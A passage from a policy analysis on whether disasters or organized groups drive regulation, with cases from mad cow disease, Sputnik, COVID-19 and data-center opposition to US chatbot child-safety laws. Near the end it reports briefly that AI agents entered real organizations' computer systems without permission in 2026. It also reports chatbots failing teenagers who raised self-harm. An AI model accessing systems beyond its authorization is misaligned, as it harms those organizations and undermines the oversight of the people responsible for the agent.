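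Mad cow disease is the obvious rival explanation, but the pattern of opposition to genetic engineering doesn't match the disease's local severity. The disease eventually killed more than 170 people in Britain and gave Europeans good reason to distrust officials who told them that their food was safe. If the size of that shock had determined the response, Britain should have led the opposition among governments, but it was not one of the five that announced the blockade. Austria had found no case in its own cattle, yet in April 1997 about 1.2 million Austrians, roughly a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering that environmental groups had organized. Austrians had read about the British cases, so the shock could still have reached them through the news.

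Americans saw the same pictures of Dolly and began growing GM crops on a large scale in 1996, but plant biotechnology never became nearly as controversial in the United States, for reasons that still puzzle researchers. The activist Jeremy Rifkin had been suing to stop field trials since 1983, so a lack of campaigners can't be the whole explanation. But the United States had no mad cow disease at the time, its regulators handled GM crops mainly under existing laws, and no small group of states could block approvals for the whole country.

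Organization alone was not enough in the European case either. The campaigns also depended on distrust and on a procedure that let a few governments stop the rest. Earlier campaigns had helped create that procedure, so a forecaster in 1998 who treated the approval rules as institutional background and the petition as public reaction would have missed the connection between them.

### Sputnik and the direction of a response

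The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. It harmed nobody, but the United States responded with more rockets, science and spending. The Soviet test of an intercontinental missile that August was militarily more important but made much less impression on the American public. A satellite passing overhead was easier to grasp, and it led people to ask whether the next one might carry a warhead.

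Much of the response to Sputnik used plans that were older than the satellite. In 1945 the engineer Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, called for a national science foundation with an initial budget of $33.5 million. Congress founded it in 1950 and gave it $3.5 million for its first full year. By 1959 its annual budget was three times its level before Sputnik. Supporters of federal money for schools had failed for years to get a general bill through Congress. They put the word "defense" in the title of a new bill, and the National Defense Education Act became law within a year of the launch.

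Without these advocates, the United States would almost certainly still have built rockets, because the armed forces were already building them and the Soviet threat was real. The rival reading is therefore right that the shock and the existing institutions were enough for that. The advocates matter more in explaining why fear of a satellite also led to spending on physics textbooks and student loans. President Eisenhower was not especially alarmed, and his opponents in the Senate helped to make the launch look like a national failure by holding hearings on it.

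After Sputnik, the United States moved faster because the people with plans ready wanted it to. This is evidence against the expectation that a warning will make people more careful. Being organized helps any group, whether or not it wants caution, including armies, laboratories and politicians looking for an issue.

### COVID-19

Covid-19 got attention but did not transform the rules on preventing pandemics, which suggests that severity alone does not determine the law. DeLeo, Birkland and colleagues counted how often new diseases came up in the *Congressional Record*, which reports what members say on the floor of Congress, and in the headlines and opening paragraphs of the *New York Times*. Their counts covered 103 quarters, from 1995 to the autumn of 2020, and they related them to the number of human cases of Covid-19, SARS, Ebola, and avian and swine influenza.

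The researchers report that about 1.7 million additional Covid-19 cases in a quarter were associated with almost 70% more entries in the *Record* and more than 300% more stories in the *Times*. These figures probably understate the effect, because the coefficients, 0.706 and 3.394, come from a negative binomial regression, which normally works on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, they would mean about twice as many entries and thirty times as many stories. The researchers also warn that they had only nine months of pandemic data.

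For the other diseases, legislators' attention followed the number of cases only loosely. Eight additional cases of avian influenza were associated with roughly a third more entries in the *Record*, while 685 additional cases of SARS were associated with about a sixth more. Avian influenza killed a large share of the few people it infected, and experts feared that it would start spreading between people. Legislators were probably responding to that possibility, which someone had to explain to them.

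DeLeo and colleagues point out that the pandemic was not a classic focusing event, because it built up over weeks, affected the whole world and was known to health officials before most of the public. American regulators issued emergency procedures for testing on January 4, 2020, two days before the first report in the *Times*. Wide coverage began only in February and March, which gave officials time to play down the danger, as President Trump reportedly did.

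Congress still acted very fast once it started. It introduced an $8.3 billion emergency bill on March 4, and the president signed it two days later. A $2 trillion relief package became law before the end of the month. This did not take a social movement, because hospitals, employers and the unemployed had obvious needs and Congress knew how to send money through existing programmes. The response is one of the best examples for the trigger view.

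But DeLeo and colleagues found that none of the eleven laws passed by the autumn tried to prevent another pandemic. They dealt with stimulus, testing and care, or relaxed the terms of existing programmes. Even during the emergency, an organized public helped shape one of them. The first relief package offered small businesses loans that they would not have to repay if they spent most of the money on wages. Owners complained to their representatives that they needed more for rent and other overheads. A bill to loosen the rule was introduced on May 26 and became law on June 5.

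Almost everybody would benefit from preventing the next pandemic, but each person would gain only a little, at an unknown date, and few belong to a group that would notice if nothing were done. In May's terms, prevention was largely a policy without a public, unlike relief for small businesses.

The lack of prevention has other explanations. The crisis was still going on, members of Congress were working from home and had fewer chances to talk to one another, and the parties disagreed about nearly everything to do with the virus. DeLeo and colleagues expected Congress to reform public health once the pandemic receded. Congress did create a White House office for pandemic preparedness in December 2022. In May 2025, members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement, and President Trump ordered new restrictions on dangerous gain-of-function research. These changes are modest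 for a disaster of that size, and they came years after the relief.

### When events lead to law, and for whom

The cases suggest that an event raises the chance that a prepared proposal will pass, and that the groups that prepared it largely determine what the law requires. The event was necessary in the oil case and strengthened an existing trend in the nuclear case, while campaigners in the GM case used events that had little to do with their target. An event's severity seems to predict the speed and amount of emergency spending better than it predicts prevention.

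This evidence exaggerates how often preparation works. Historians write about movements that achieved something, and groups that prepared carefully for an event that never came have left few traces.

The rule also has exceptions. After very large shocks, governments may act through their own staff and agencies before outside groups can do much, as they did with the pandemic relief and with aviation security after September 11. People sometimes credit an event with a law that came before it. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention, the first treaty on protecting the ozone layer, in March 1985. British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole that May, but AI Impacts lists the convention among the discovery's results. The discovery did help bring about the stricter Montreal Protocol of 1987, which governments could negotiate quickly because they had already begun.

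Organized groups can also prevent a law. School shootings in the United States meet nearly every condition for a focusing event, but they seldom change policy. DeLeo and colleagues explain that in bitter conflicts like this, advocates flood the debate with their own account of the problem to keep rivals off the agenda. More preparation on both sides could then lead to more argument after each event without leading to more legislation. Forecasters who count only the groups in favour of a rule will overestimate the chance that the next disaster leads to it.

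Industry groups often have the most money and the best access after an accident, and they don't always try to block rules. Some argue that nobody could have foreseen what happened, which presents a failure of management as bad luck. Others look for rules they can accept. American makers of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer had resisted controls for years, but in 1986 they backed international limits, which would also bind their foreign competitors. Nuclear utilities responded to Three Mile Island by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979 to inspect one another's plants. They had good reason to want safer reactors, since another accident anywhere could have ruined all of them, and to show that the industry could supervise itself. Regulators came to rely on the institute for part of that supervision.

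## Opposition that began without an AI disaster

Opposition to data centers, the large buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI models, grew in the United States without a famous accident like the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) cites a count by Heatmap Pro, a research service, of more than 530 counties and municipalities that had restricted or banned data center construction by August 2026. These restrictions are evidence that laws don't come only from AI accidents.

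### From neighbours to a national movement

On November 16, 2022, two weeks before the launch of ChatGPT, neighbours in the Bren Mar district near Alexandria, Virginia, persuaded a county planning commission to put off a $165 million data center indefinitely. The following June, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million project, and the new board cancelled it. In November 2024, residents of Warrenton, Virginia, voted out every council member who had backed an Amazon data center.

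These cases come from Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, a survey of the opposition up to March 2025. It found 142 groups in 24 states. Some were a few neighbours with a social media page and a petition, usually formed to oppose one proposed building. Others were chapters of national organizations such as the Sierra Club, with paid staff and money for lawsuits. Virginia had 42 of the groups. Conservation and homeowners' associations there founded the Data Center Reform Coalition in 2023, and by the time of the survey it coordinated 41 organizations.

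National campaigns came later. In October 2025 the environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a national moratorium on new data centers. It says it was the first national group to do so, and that more than 250 organizations had joined the call by February 2026. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the civil rights organization NAACP were backing a coalition of 500 groups. In July the campaign group Humans First organized protests against data centers.

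Residents who oppose data centers complain about electricity bills, water, noise, lost farmland and home values. Democrats tend to stress the environment and Republicans the tax breaks, but opposition comes from both parties. Data Center Watch found that 55% of the politicians who had publicly opposed large projects in their own districts were Republicans.

The complaint about electricity bills arises because new data centers often need new power lines, which other customers can end up paying for. The Union of Concerned Scientists examined 130 transmission projects that were approved in 2024 solely to connect private data centers in seven mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states. The projects cost about $4.3 billion, and NationofChange reports that utilities recovered more than 95% of that from all their customers instead of billing the companies that had asked for the connections. Opponents can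 therefore make a specific demand that a utility regulator can grant, which is that those companies pay for their own connections.

Other demands go to town councils and zoning boards, which decide what developers may build and where, to courts, which hear challenges to those decisions, and to legislatures, which control tax breaks. At least three lawsuits have held up a $24.7 billion project in Prince William County, Virginia. Opponents also target the officials themselves, as in Cascade Locks and Warrenton. Pluribus News reports that in April 2026 voters in Festus, Missouri, removed four council members who had supported a $6 billion project. Officials in other towns can read about such results before they vote on a project, so a recall is the kind of foreseeable penalty that could deter decision-makers in Tan's model.

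The government body that opponents petition affects what they ask for. A town that permanently banned data centers would almost certainly lose in court because it would be excluding a lawful use of land, according to The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026). Local governments have therefore turned to moratoriums, which are easier to defend because they give officials time to write rules. A forecaster who saw only these temporary halts might conclude that residents wanted a pause, when many of them wanted a permanent ban.

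### Nine days in New Brunswick

Opposition can work quickly, as it did in New Brunswick, New Jersey. The city had tried for years to redevelop 22 acres of old industrial land along Jersey Avenue, and a 2020 plan included a public park. In September 2025, Amzak Capital Management, a Florida investment firm, took over several of the properties after the previous owners failed to repay a $27.8 million loan.

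On February 4, 2026, New Brunswick's city council gave a new redevelopment plan its first reading. The city had not made the text public, according to Jersey Digs' *New Brunswick Residents Win Fight Against Data Center*. Around February 9, officials disclosed that the plan, which no longer included the park, allowed a 27,000-square-foot data center close to homes and a middle school.

At least three groups organized against the proposed data center in New Brunswick. WRSU's *New Brunswick City Council cancels proposed data center* names NJ Build Up Resistance Now, which urged people to come and speak, and Climate Revolution Action Network, whose organizers addressed the crowd. The third group, Food & Water Watch, had a senior organizer for central New Jersey. When the council met on February 18, hundreds of people came in the rain, and dozens who could not get in chanted outside.

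Residents had expected a fight, but New Brunswick's own administration asked the council to remove data centers from the permitted uses and restore the park to the plan. The council agreed and, after hearing the public, adopted the amended plan 5–0. Several residents who had come to argue against the data center thanked the council and raised other issues. Some complained that they had learned of the plan only days before, Knapp (2026) reports in *New Brunswick rejects data center plan following public backlash*. Others asked the city to double the share of affordable apartments from 10% to 20%. Officials replied that the city already exceeded its obligations, and the share stayed at 10%.

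The trigger was a plan for a small data center that had not yet harmed anyone. A defender of the trigger view could still fairly call the opposition a reaction, since nobody would have filled City Hall without news of the plan, and nine days is about as fast as local government ever moves. But the groups had staff, contacts and a demand before they knew that the plan existed. Food & Water Watch's *New Brunswick City Council Rejects Data Center* (2026) dates its call for a moratorium to the previous October. In the earlier calculation about fading attention, such a group needs almost no time to prepare, so it can win after a very minor event.

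The city also gave up little by granting the protesters' demand. The data center plan was not final and still needed the electric utility's approval, and the developer could still build several hundred apartments. The same crowd won no concessions on affordable housing that evening, so the size of a protest doesn't by itself explain what a government concedes.

### What the counts measure

Data Center Watch publishes the most widely quoted figures on the movement. In the first three months of 2026, the number of active groups rose from 396 to 833, and opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that these disruptions roughly matched the total for all of 2025.

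Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security company 10a Labs, publishes summaries and sells detailed reports on the political risks to data center projects. Customers would presumably need those reports less if opposition were rare, which is a reason to examine the project's definitions but not to dismiss its numbers.

The 833 groups in Data Center Watch's count include informal sets of residents as well as legally established organizations, and some oppose only the power plants or transmission lines a data center would need. Data Center Watch's first survey covered only the 28 states where the largest technology companies were planning big projects, while the latest count covers 49. Some of the increase since early 2025 could therefore come from looking in more places, although that is unlikely to explain a doubling in a single quarter.

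A project counts as "blocked" if the authorities refuse a permit or the developer withdraws in response to local opposition. It counts as "delayed" if its timetable has slipped but the developer is still pursuing it. Data Center Watch warns against blaming delays on opponents alone, because power supply, regulation and market conditions also hold up projects. In Wake County, North Carolina, for instance, a developer withdrew a 250-megawatt project after protests and petitions but cited changes to the zoning rules, which residents may also have prompted.

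The dollar totals are less reliable than the project counts because a few very large projects dominate them. The Prince William County project made up more than half of the $46 billion in delayed projects in the first survey. Heatmap Pro's count of local restrictions is probably a better measure, since each restriction is an official act that anyone can look up.

Polls also show a large change in opinion. In March 2026, Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found 71% opposed to an AI data center nearby, including 48% strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear plant, and opposition to nuclear plants had never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. Heatmap has asked registered voters the same question four times. They were evenly divided in August 2025, with 42% opposed, but about 75% were opposed a year later.

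The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* is the most informative survey for the trigger view. Opposition to local data centers rose from 49% in its spring survey to 61% in one that ended on July 19, 2026. Its figures are lower than Gallup's, probably because it let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed the centers. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to be bad for the country hardly moved, from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about two thirds. If a growing fear of AI had caused the opposition, it should have shown up in those answers. Frequent AI users were also about as opposed to a local data center as people who never used AI.

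### New York's order and the bill behind it

By the spring of 2026 the campaign had reached state legislatures. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums during the first quarter. In April, Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first, covering data centers that draw 20 megawatts or more, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. According to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*, she said she would have signed it if it had exempted one project in the town of Jay that had strong local support.

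New York has two data center moratoriums, and only one is in force. On June 4 the legislature passed a bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would stop certain permits for a year for data centers using at least 20 megawatts, and would require data centers to produce their own energy, part of it from renewable sources.

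Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the bill. In May she had told reporters she wasn't considering an outright moratorium, because she didn't want to be inhospitable to a growing industry. On July 14 she imposed one through Executive Order 62. It pauses state environmental permits for up to a year for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more, while state agencies study the effects on power, water and noise. Applications that were already complete can go ahead.

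| | The legislature's bill | The governor's order |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Passed June 4, 2026 | Signed July 14, 2026 |
| Smallest data center covered | 20 megawatts | 50 megawatts |
| Length of pause | One year | Up to one year |
| Own power supply | Required, partly renewable | Not required |
| Status in early December | Awaiting the governor's decision | In force |

Hochul said she changed her mind because of the scale of the 30 pending applications. She was also running for re-election and put the moratorium in her advertisements. Towns had acted before she did. In June, East Fishkill, in the Hudson Valley, adopted a three-year moratorium to stop a 1,000-megawatt data center that could have been the state's largest, after what WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan* (2026) describes as a massive outcry. A poll in August found that voters favoured her order by two to one. But in October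 only 2% of likely voters called data centers the most important issue in the race, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). This is consistent with Lippmann's view of the public as bystanders who will support a side once somebody offers them one.

Public anger can explain why Hochul acted, but not why the threshold is 50 megawatts. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers her order to the bill. A reporter on WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026) said the companies are "kind of okay" with the order and hate the bill. Campaigners made some kind of moratorium hard to avoid, and the industry's preferences probably influenced which kind the governor chose.

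In early December the bill had not yet reached Governor Hochul, who has until the end of the year to sign or veto it. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that many upstate residents and environmental advocates want her to sign. Both votes were just above the two thirds needed to override a veto, but New York's legislators very rarely try to override one. In November she vetoed a bill requiring AI platforms to warn users about inaccurate answers. That bill had passed almost unanimously, but *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it.

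Texas has also paused permits for large data centers, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Elsewhere, most efforts so far are promises and drafts. In New Mexico, four legislators proposed a statewide moratorium in July, and colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". By September the Democratic candidate for governor, Deb Haaland, had adopted the idea. She won, and has pledged to pause large projects by executive order on her first day in office. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) describes plans for a moratorium of perhaps 18 months, a bill making data centers pay their own energy costs and, from a handful of Democrats, a complete ban.

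The New Mexico campaigners have won new allies, some of whom had supported Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre data center campus in the south of the state for Oracle and OpenAI. One of the original sponsors, Micaela Lara Cadena, accuses House leaders of taking over the cause to dilute it. Her complaint may be unfair to legislators who changed their minds after hearing from constituents. The argument has moved from whether to have a pause to what must happen before it ends, which people who only wanted something done will find harder to follow.

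In Colorado, at least 18 cities and towns have moratoriums on data centers, but two competing state bills failed in 2026. The governor-elect, Phil Weiser, wants a law protecting residents from higher electricity bills, though he is open to tax breaks for data centers in towns that are losing coal plants. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers* (2026) also reports that a legislator is drafting a statewide moratorium on the largest data centers. The two states may therefore end up with different laws, though neither has had an AI accident.

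### Neighbours, outside money and projects that move

The usual objection to treating data center opponents as a force in AI policy is that they only want the building somewhere else. Gallup describes the attitude as "not in my backyard". However, Pew Research Center found that living close to a data center had little effect on opinions, which is evidence against a purely local explanation. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) cites a survey by the advisory firm Milltown Partners in which only 8% of opponents lived near a data center. This is weaker evidence because it depends on people knowing what is near them, and Pew found that about 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data center.

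However, self-interest can also lead people who live far from a data center to oppose it, because a utility may spread the cost of new power lines over all its customers. In the Milltown survey, 67% of voters pointed to rising energy bills and about half to the local environment. But Bove writes that in most of the country, data centers have probably affected prices less than storm damage and utilities' other investments have.

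Miquel Vila, who leads Data Center Watch's research, thinks some opponents see stopping data centers as a way to stop AI. "What they oppose is AI," he told Bove. That is surely true of some people, but most of the reasons people gave Gallup concerned resources, pollution, local life or money. AI itself accounted for most of the rest. The Annenberg results also suggest that the recent growth in opposition did not come from a change in people's views of AI.

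A group acting out of self-interest still counts as a public by Dewey's definition, but its motive helps predict how a conflict will end. Hochul has suggested that developers pay a host community $1 million per megawatt. The 1,000-megawatt project near East Fishkill would then have owed $1 billion, and a town might well vote differently if offered that much. Such a payment could not win over people who want to stop AI.

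Others say that the opposition is not really local. Kevin O'Leary, an investor behind a $100 billion project in Utah, claims that national groups opposing data centers receive money from Chinese entities. Experts told Rogelberg that the opposition is organic and that there is little evidence for the claim. Residents in Virginia and Oregon were also winning fights years before the national campaign for a moratorium, which counts against it. National organizations do bring in outside money and staff, as they did in New Brunswick, but so does the industry. Meta spent more than $6 million on advertisements praising data centers in eight states and Washington. Outside staff and money make a group better organized, but they would make its demands insincere only if the residents didn't share them.

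The most serious objection is that blocked projects move. In May 2024 the developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion project in Arizona after residents pressed the authorities not to rezone the land. Three months later it announced a similar project near an airport in the same area, with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats the new project as separate, so the withdrawn one stays on the list of blocked projects. It makes up more than three quarters of the $18 billion total in the first survey. Another company on that list returned to its original site in Virginia with a smaller building.

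Moving still costs time, and how much depends on how common opposition is. Suppose each site a developer tries has a chance b of being blocked, each failure costs nine months, and the developer keeps going until a site succeeds. The expected delay in months is

9 × b/(1 − b).

If a fifth of sites fail, the average delay is a little over two months, which a large company would hardly notice. If half fail, it is nine months, and if four fifths fail, it is three years. Local opposition could therefore look harmless for a long time and then become a serious obstacle fairly quickly. The formula overstates the delay for developers who pursue several sites at once or know where they are welcome. Statewide moratoriums make both strategies less effective because they rule out many sites together.

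There is little sign so far of a national slowdown in data center construction. The largest American technology companies planned a record $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it for data centers. The $130 billion in disrupted projects isn't directly comparable, because it includes projects that may only be late and spending that would have been spread over many years. For now, the opposition has more clearly changed where companies build and on what terms than how much they build.

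### Unions and firing by algorithm

In 2025 the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored a bill that its supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. In California, a bill's sponsor is often an outside organization that helps write the bill and campaigns for it, while a legislator introduces it. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced this one. It would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker, and required them to tell workers when they used such systems.

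The legislature passed the bill in September 2025, despite opposition from the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October, saying he shared the concern behind it but that its restrictions were too broad and its notice requirements would cover even innocuous software.

After the bill failed, the federation still had its members, its lobbyists and its allies in the legislature, and it now had the governor's objections in writing. The unions tried again, and in September 2026 California adopted a law against leaving firing decisions to AI alone. The formula L = f(S) gives no reason to expect a failed bill to return when no accident prompted it.

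Concern about AI and jobs had grown in the meantime, which may have made the second bill harder to refuse. The unions had helped spread that concern, so its effect is difficult to separate from that of their persistence. But public mood alone would not have produced a rule about who decides to fire someone. Polls show people worrying about losing their jobs to AI, which this law does nothing to prevent. The law deals with the right to have a human answer for a dismissal, which unions have bargained over for generations.

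### Marches for a pause

Far fewer people have joined the protests whose demands are closest to those of AI safety writers. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. In June 2025 about 60 of its supporters gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office to accuse the company of breaking its promises on safety testing. In February 2026 PauseAI and another group, Pull the Plug, led a few hundred people on a march past the London offices of several AI companies.

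Roughly as many people came out in New Brunswick, a city of about 55,000, over a building smaller than a supermarket. The comparison is a little unfair, because those residents were defending a particular place on a particular night, but it shows what PauseAI lacks. New Brunswick's council could grant everything the crowd wanted within an hour, and the residents would see the park. A worldwide pause is close to what May calls a policy without a public, because no existing body can grant it and its benefit would be a disaster that doesn't happen.

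A small group can still have influence. Two months after the protest at Google DeepMind, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organized by PauseAI that made much the same complaint. One legislator's signature can matter more than a large march, although these signatures did not commit anyone to a bill.

PauseAI could also gain from the campaign against data centers, since a halt on construction would slow AI development whatever its supporters' reasons. The alliance might end if developers addressed local complaints, because many residents would accept a quiet data center that generated its own power and paid the town well. PauseAI's members would still want to stop the AI work done there.

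The trigger view is more convincing for PauseAI than for either of the larger cases. Residents and unions already had something at stake, and there were bodies that could act on their demands. PauseAI has a demand and some organization, but few people feel the danger in their daily lives, so it may well need an event to draw as many people as data centers drew to town councils.

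## AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 and the laws that followed

In the summer of 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic entered the computer systems of real organizations without permission, and both companies admitted it. These were roughly the kind of events that campaigners for a pause might need, but by early December Congress had passed no law in response. About a dozen states, however, passed laws on chatbots in the first half of 2026 alone, in response to a series of teenagers' deaths that families blamed on such chatbots.

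Some of the teenagers' parents became campaigners, and child-safety groups with staff and proposals were already working on the subject. Almost nobody outside the industry and government was organized around the danger from agents. But the agent incidents are also much more recent, harmed organizations more than people, and came after most state legislatures had adjourned, so the contrast doesn't show that organization made the difference.

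### Parents who became campaigners

Megan Garcia, a lawyer, lost her 14-year-old son in 2024. He had been using Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots that act as a friend, partner or counsellor over many conversations. That autumn she sued Google and the company behind Character.AI. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) quotes her telling senators that she was the first person in the United States to bring a wrongful death suit of this kind against an AI company. She agreed to settle in January 2026.

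Later that autumn, a mother from Texas, who testified to the Senate as Jane Doe, sued the same company over harm to her son, who survived. She told the Senate Judiciary Committee that learning about Garcia "gave me the courage to start my own fight" (*Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine, from California, sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. By the time Matthew testified the next month, they had set up a foundation in Adam's name.

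All three families were represented at the hearing Senator Josh Hawley chaired on September 16, 2025. Doe asked for safety tests and outside certification before companies release AI products to children. She also wanted families to keep the right to sue in open court. By her account, the company had forced her dispute into private arbitration, arguing that a contract her son supposedly accepted at 15 capped its liability at $100. Her demand about arbitration came from her own attempt to get a remedy, and an opinion poll would be unlikely to reveal it.

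The parents appeared alongside Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates films, games and apps for families. In his *Written Testimony*, Torney (2025) cited the group's survey, which found that 72% of teenagers had used AI companions. The group and researchers at Stanford had also tested chatbots, using accounts that posed as teenagers. Meta's chatbot responded appropriately in only about one in five conversations that clearly raised self-harm. The tests were designed to find failures, so they don't measure how often an ordinary teenager would meet one, but they gave the senators evidence that did not depend on any family's case. Common Sense Media had also started a petition asking Meta to switch off its companions for users under 18.

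The hearing was partly the kind of reaction the trigger view describes, since none of these parents would have been lobbying on chatbots if their children had come to no harm. But lawsuits, testimony and the help of an established organization turned their separate injuries into one political issue, much as Dewey thought publics form. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, had already opened an inquiry into seven companies' chatbots earlier in September. Two days after the hearing, Hawley demanded documents from five companies, including Meta, whose chief executive had declined an invitation to attend or send a representative.

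### Two California bills and a ballot measure

California's legislature was already considering a chatbot bill, SB 243, when Adam Raine died. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* dates the bill's introduction to January 2025, about three months after Garcia filed her suit. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, held a press conference with Garcia, who testified for it at several hearings. When the Raines sued in August, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature. According to Padilla's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, the bill passed the Assembly 59–1 and the Senate 33–3. Governor Newsom signed it on October 13.

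California's SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide, including referral to crisis services. Companies must also remind children that they are talking to a machine and suggest breaks, and families can sue over violations. Pluribus News reported that New York Governor Hochul had already signed similar rules on reminders and crisis referrals as part of the 2025 state budget, although California's law was the first with protections specifically for minors.

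Legislators amended SB 243 considerably, and its supporters changed as a result. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, opposed the bill at first but supported it after the amendments, CalMatters (2025) reported. Two campaign groups, Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight, withdrew their support because they thought the amendments conceded too much. They put their effort into a stricter bill, AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed. It would have kept chatbots from children unless the company could show that the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harming a child.

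Garcia welcomed SB 243 as the law she had worked for, while James Steyer, who heads Common Sense Media, called it "basically a Nothing Burger". Members of an organized public can therefore disagree about whether they have won. The two bills are also evidence against L = f(S), because the same governor acted on both in the same month after the same deaths, and only one became law. Industry lobbying is part of the explanation. Tech Oversight's California branch, itself an opponent of the companies, estimated that they spent at least $2.5 million against the chatbot bills in the first six months of the session.

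Common Sense Media promised to bring AB 1064's ideas back in 2026 and prepared a ballot initiative to appeal to voters directly. OpenAI responded with its own initiative, which largely restated existing law. Each measure provided that whichever got more votes would prevail. In January 2026 the two sides merged their initiatives, according to CalMatters (2026). The alliance was surprising because OpenAI's lobbyists had worked against AB 1064 months earlier, as KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* pointed out. Some advocates suspected that OpenAI feared something worse, such as Australia's ban on social media for children under 16. A critic quoted by LAist objected that if voters approved the measure, any later change would need the approval of two thirds of the legislature.

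The legislature then passed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, by 39–0 in the Senate and 64–4 in the Assembly. Padilla and Buffy Wicks wrote the bill with Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had written AB 1064. OpenAI supported it, and Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026.

| | SB 243 | AB 1064 | Adam's Law (SB 1119) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Signed, October 2025 | Vetoed, October 2025 | Signed, September 2026 |
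| Main protection for children | Reminders, breaks and crisis referrals | No chatbot unless the company shows it is not foreseeably capable of harm | Time limits, parental controls, risk assessments and audits |
| Child-safety groups | Two leading groups withdrew support | Supported it | Worked with the authors |
| Industry | A trade group supported the final version | OpenAI and trade groups opposed it | OpenAI supported it |

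Adam's Law limits children by default to one hour of companion chatbot use at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. Companies must assess a new chatbot's risks to children before releasing it. Most duties begin in July 2027, and the first audits are due by January 2029, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

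Both sides could claim a partial win. The law adopts AB 1064's list of harmful outputs but requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent them, which is easier to satisfy than showing that no harm is foreseeable. The trigger view can also explain part of this outcome, since more families had sued in the meantime and legislators had more reason to act. It explains the law's content less well, because its drafters combined provisions from earlier bills and negotiated for months with the groups and companies that had fought over them. The content therefore depended heavily on who had stayed involved in the debate.

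### Other states and Congress

The deaths were national news, but the laws that followed differed from state to state. New York and California were the first to legislate, although Garcia lives in Florida. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states that enacted companion chatbot laws in the first half of 2026. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to refer those at risk of suicide to crisis services. Oregon also lets people sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Tennessee passed a narrow law that stops AI systems from posing as licensed mental health professionals, and Arizona's governor vetoed her state's bill.

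Many other bills had not yet passed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Tech Oversight (2026) complained in June that technology companies had "killed or gutted" such bills in state after state. It made an exception for New York's second chatbot bill, saying that lawmakers, the state's attorney general and child-safety advocates had written it without the industry. The state's Business Council called the bill unworkable and warned that it would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools. Hochul signed it on October 28. Among other things, the law forbids chatbots to tell children that the chatbot has feelings or a personal relationship with them.

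Parents' testimony in several states seems to have mattered. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* (2026) mentions it in explaining why companion chatbots were among the most popular AI subjects in state legislatures. Tulfo and Liu (2026), in *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*, also credit the lawsuits with helping to set off the wave of bills. One sponsor, Lisa Callan of Washington, told them she would have preferred a national law but that her state couldn't wait for one.

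Congress has not passed a chatbot law, more than a year after the parents testified. In the autumn of 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and make every chatbot user prove their age. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, but the full Senate had not voted on it. A separate bill, the CHATBOT Act, relies on parental controls. In June the House passed a package on children's online safety, including rules for chatbots, by 266 votes to 117.

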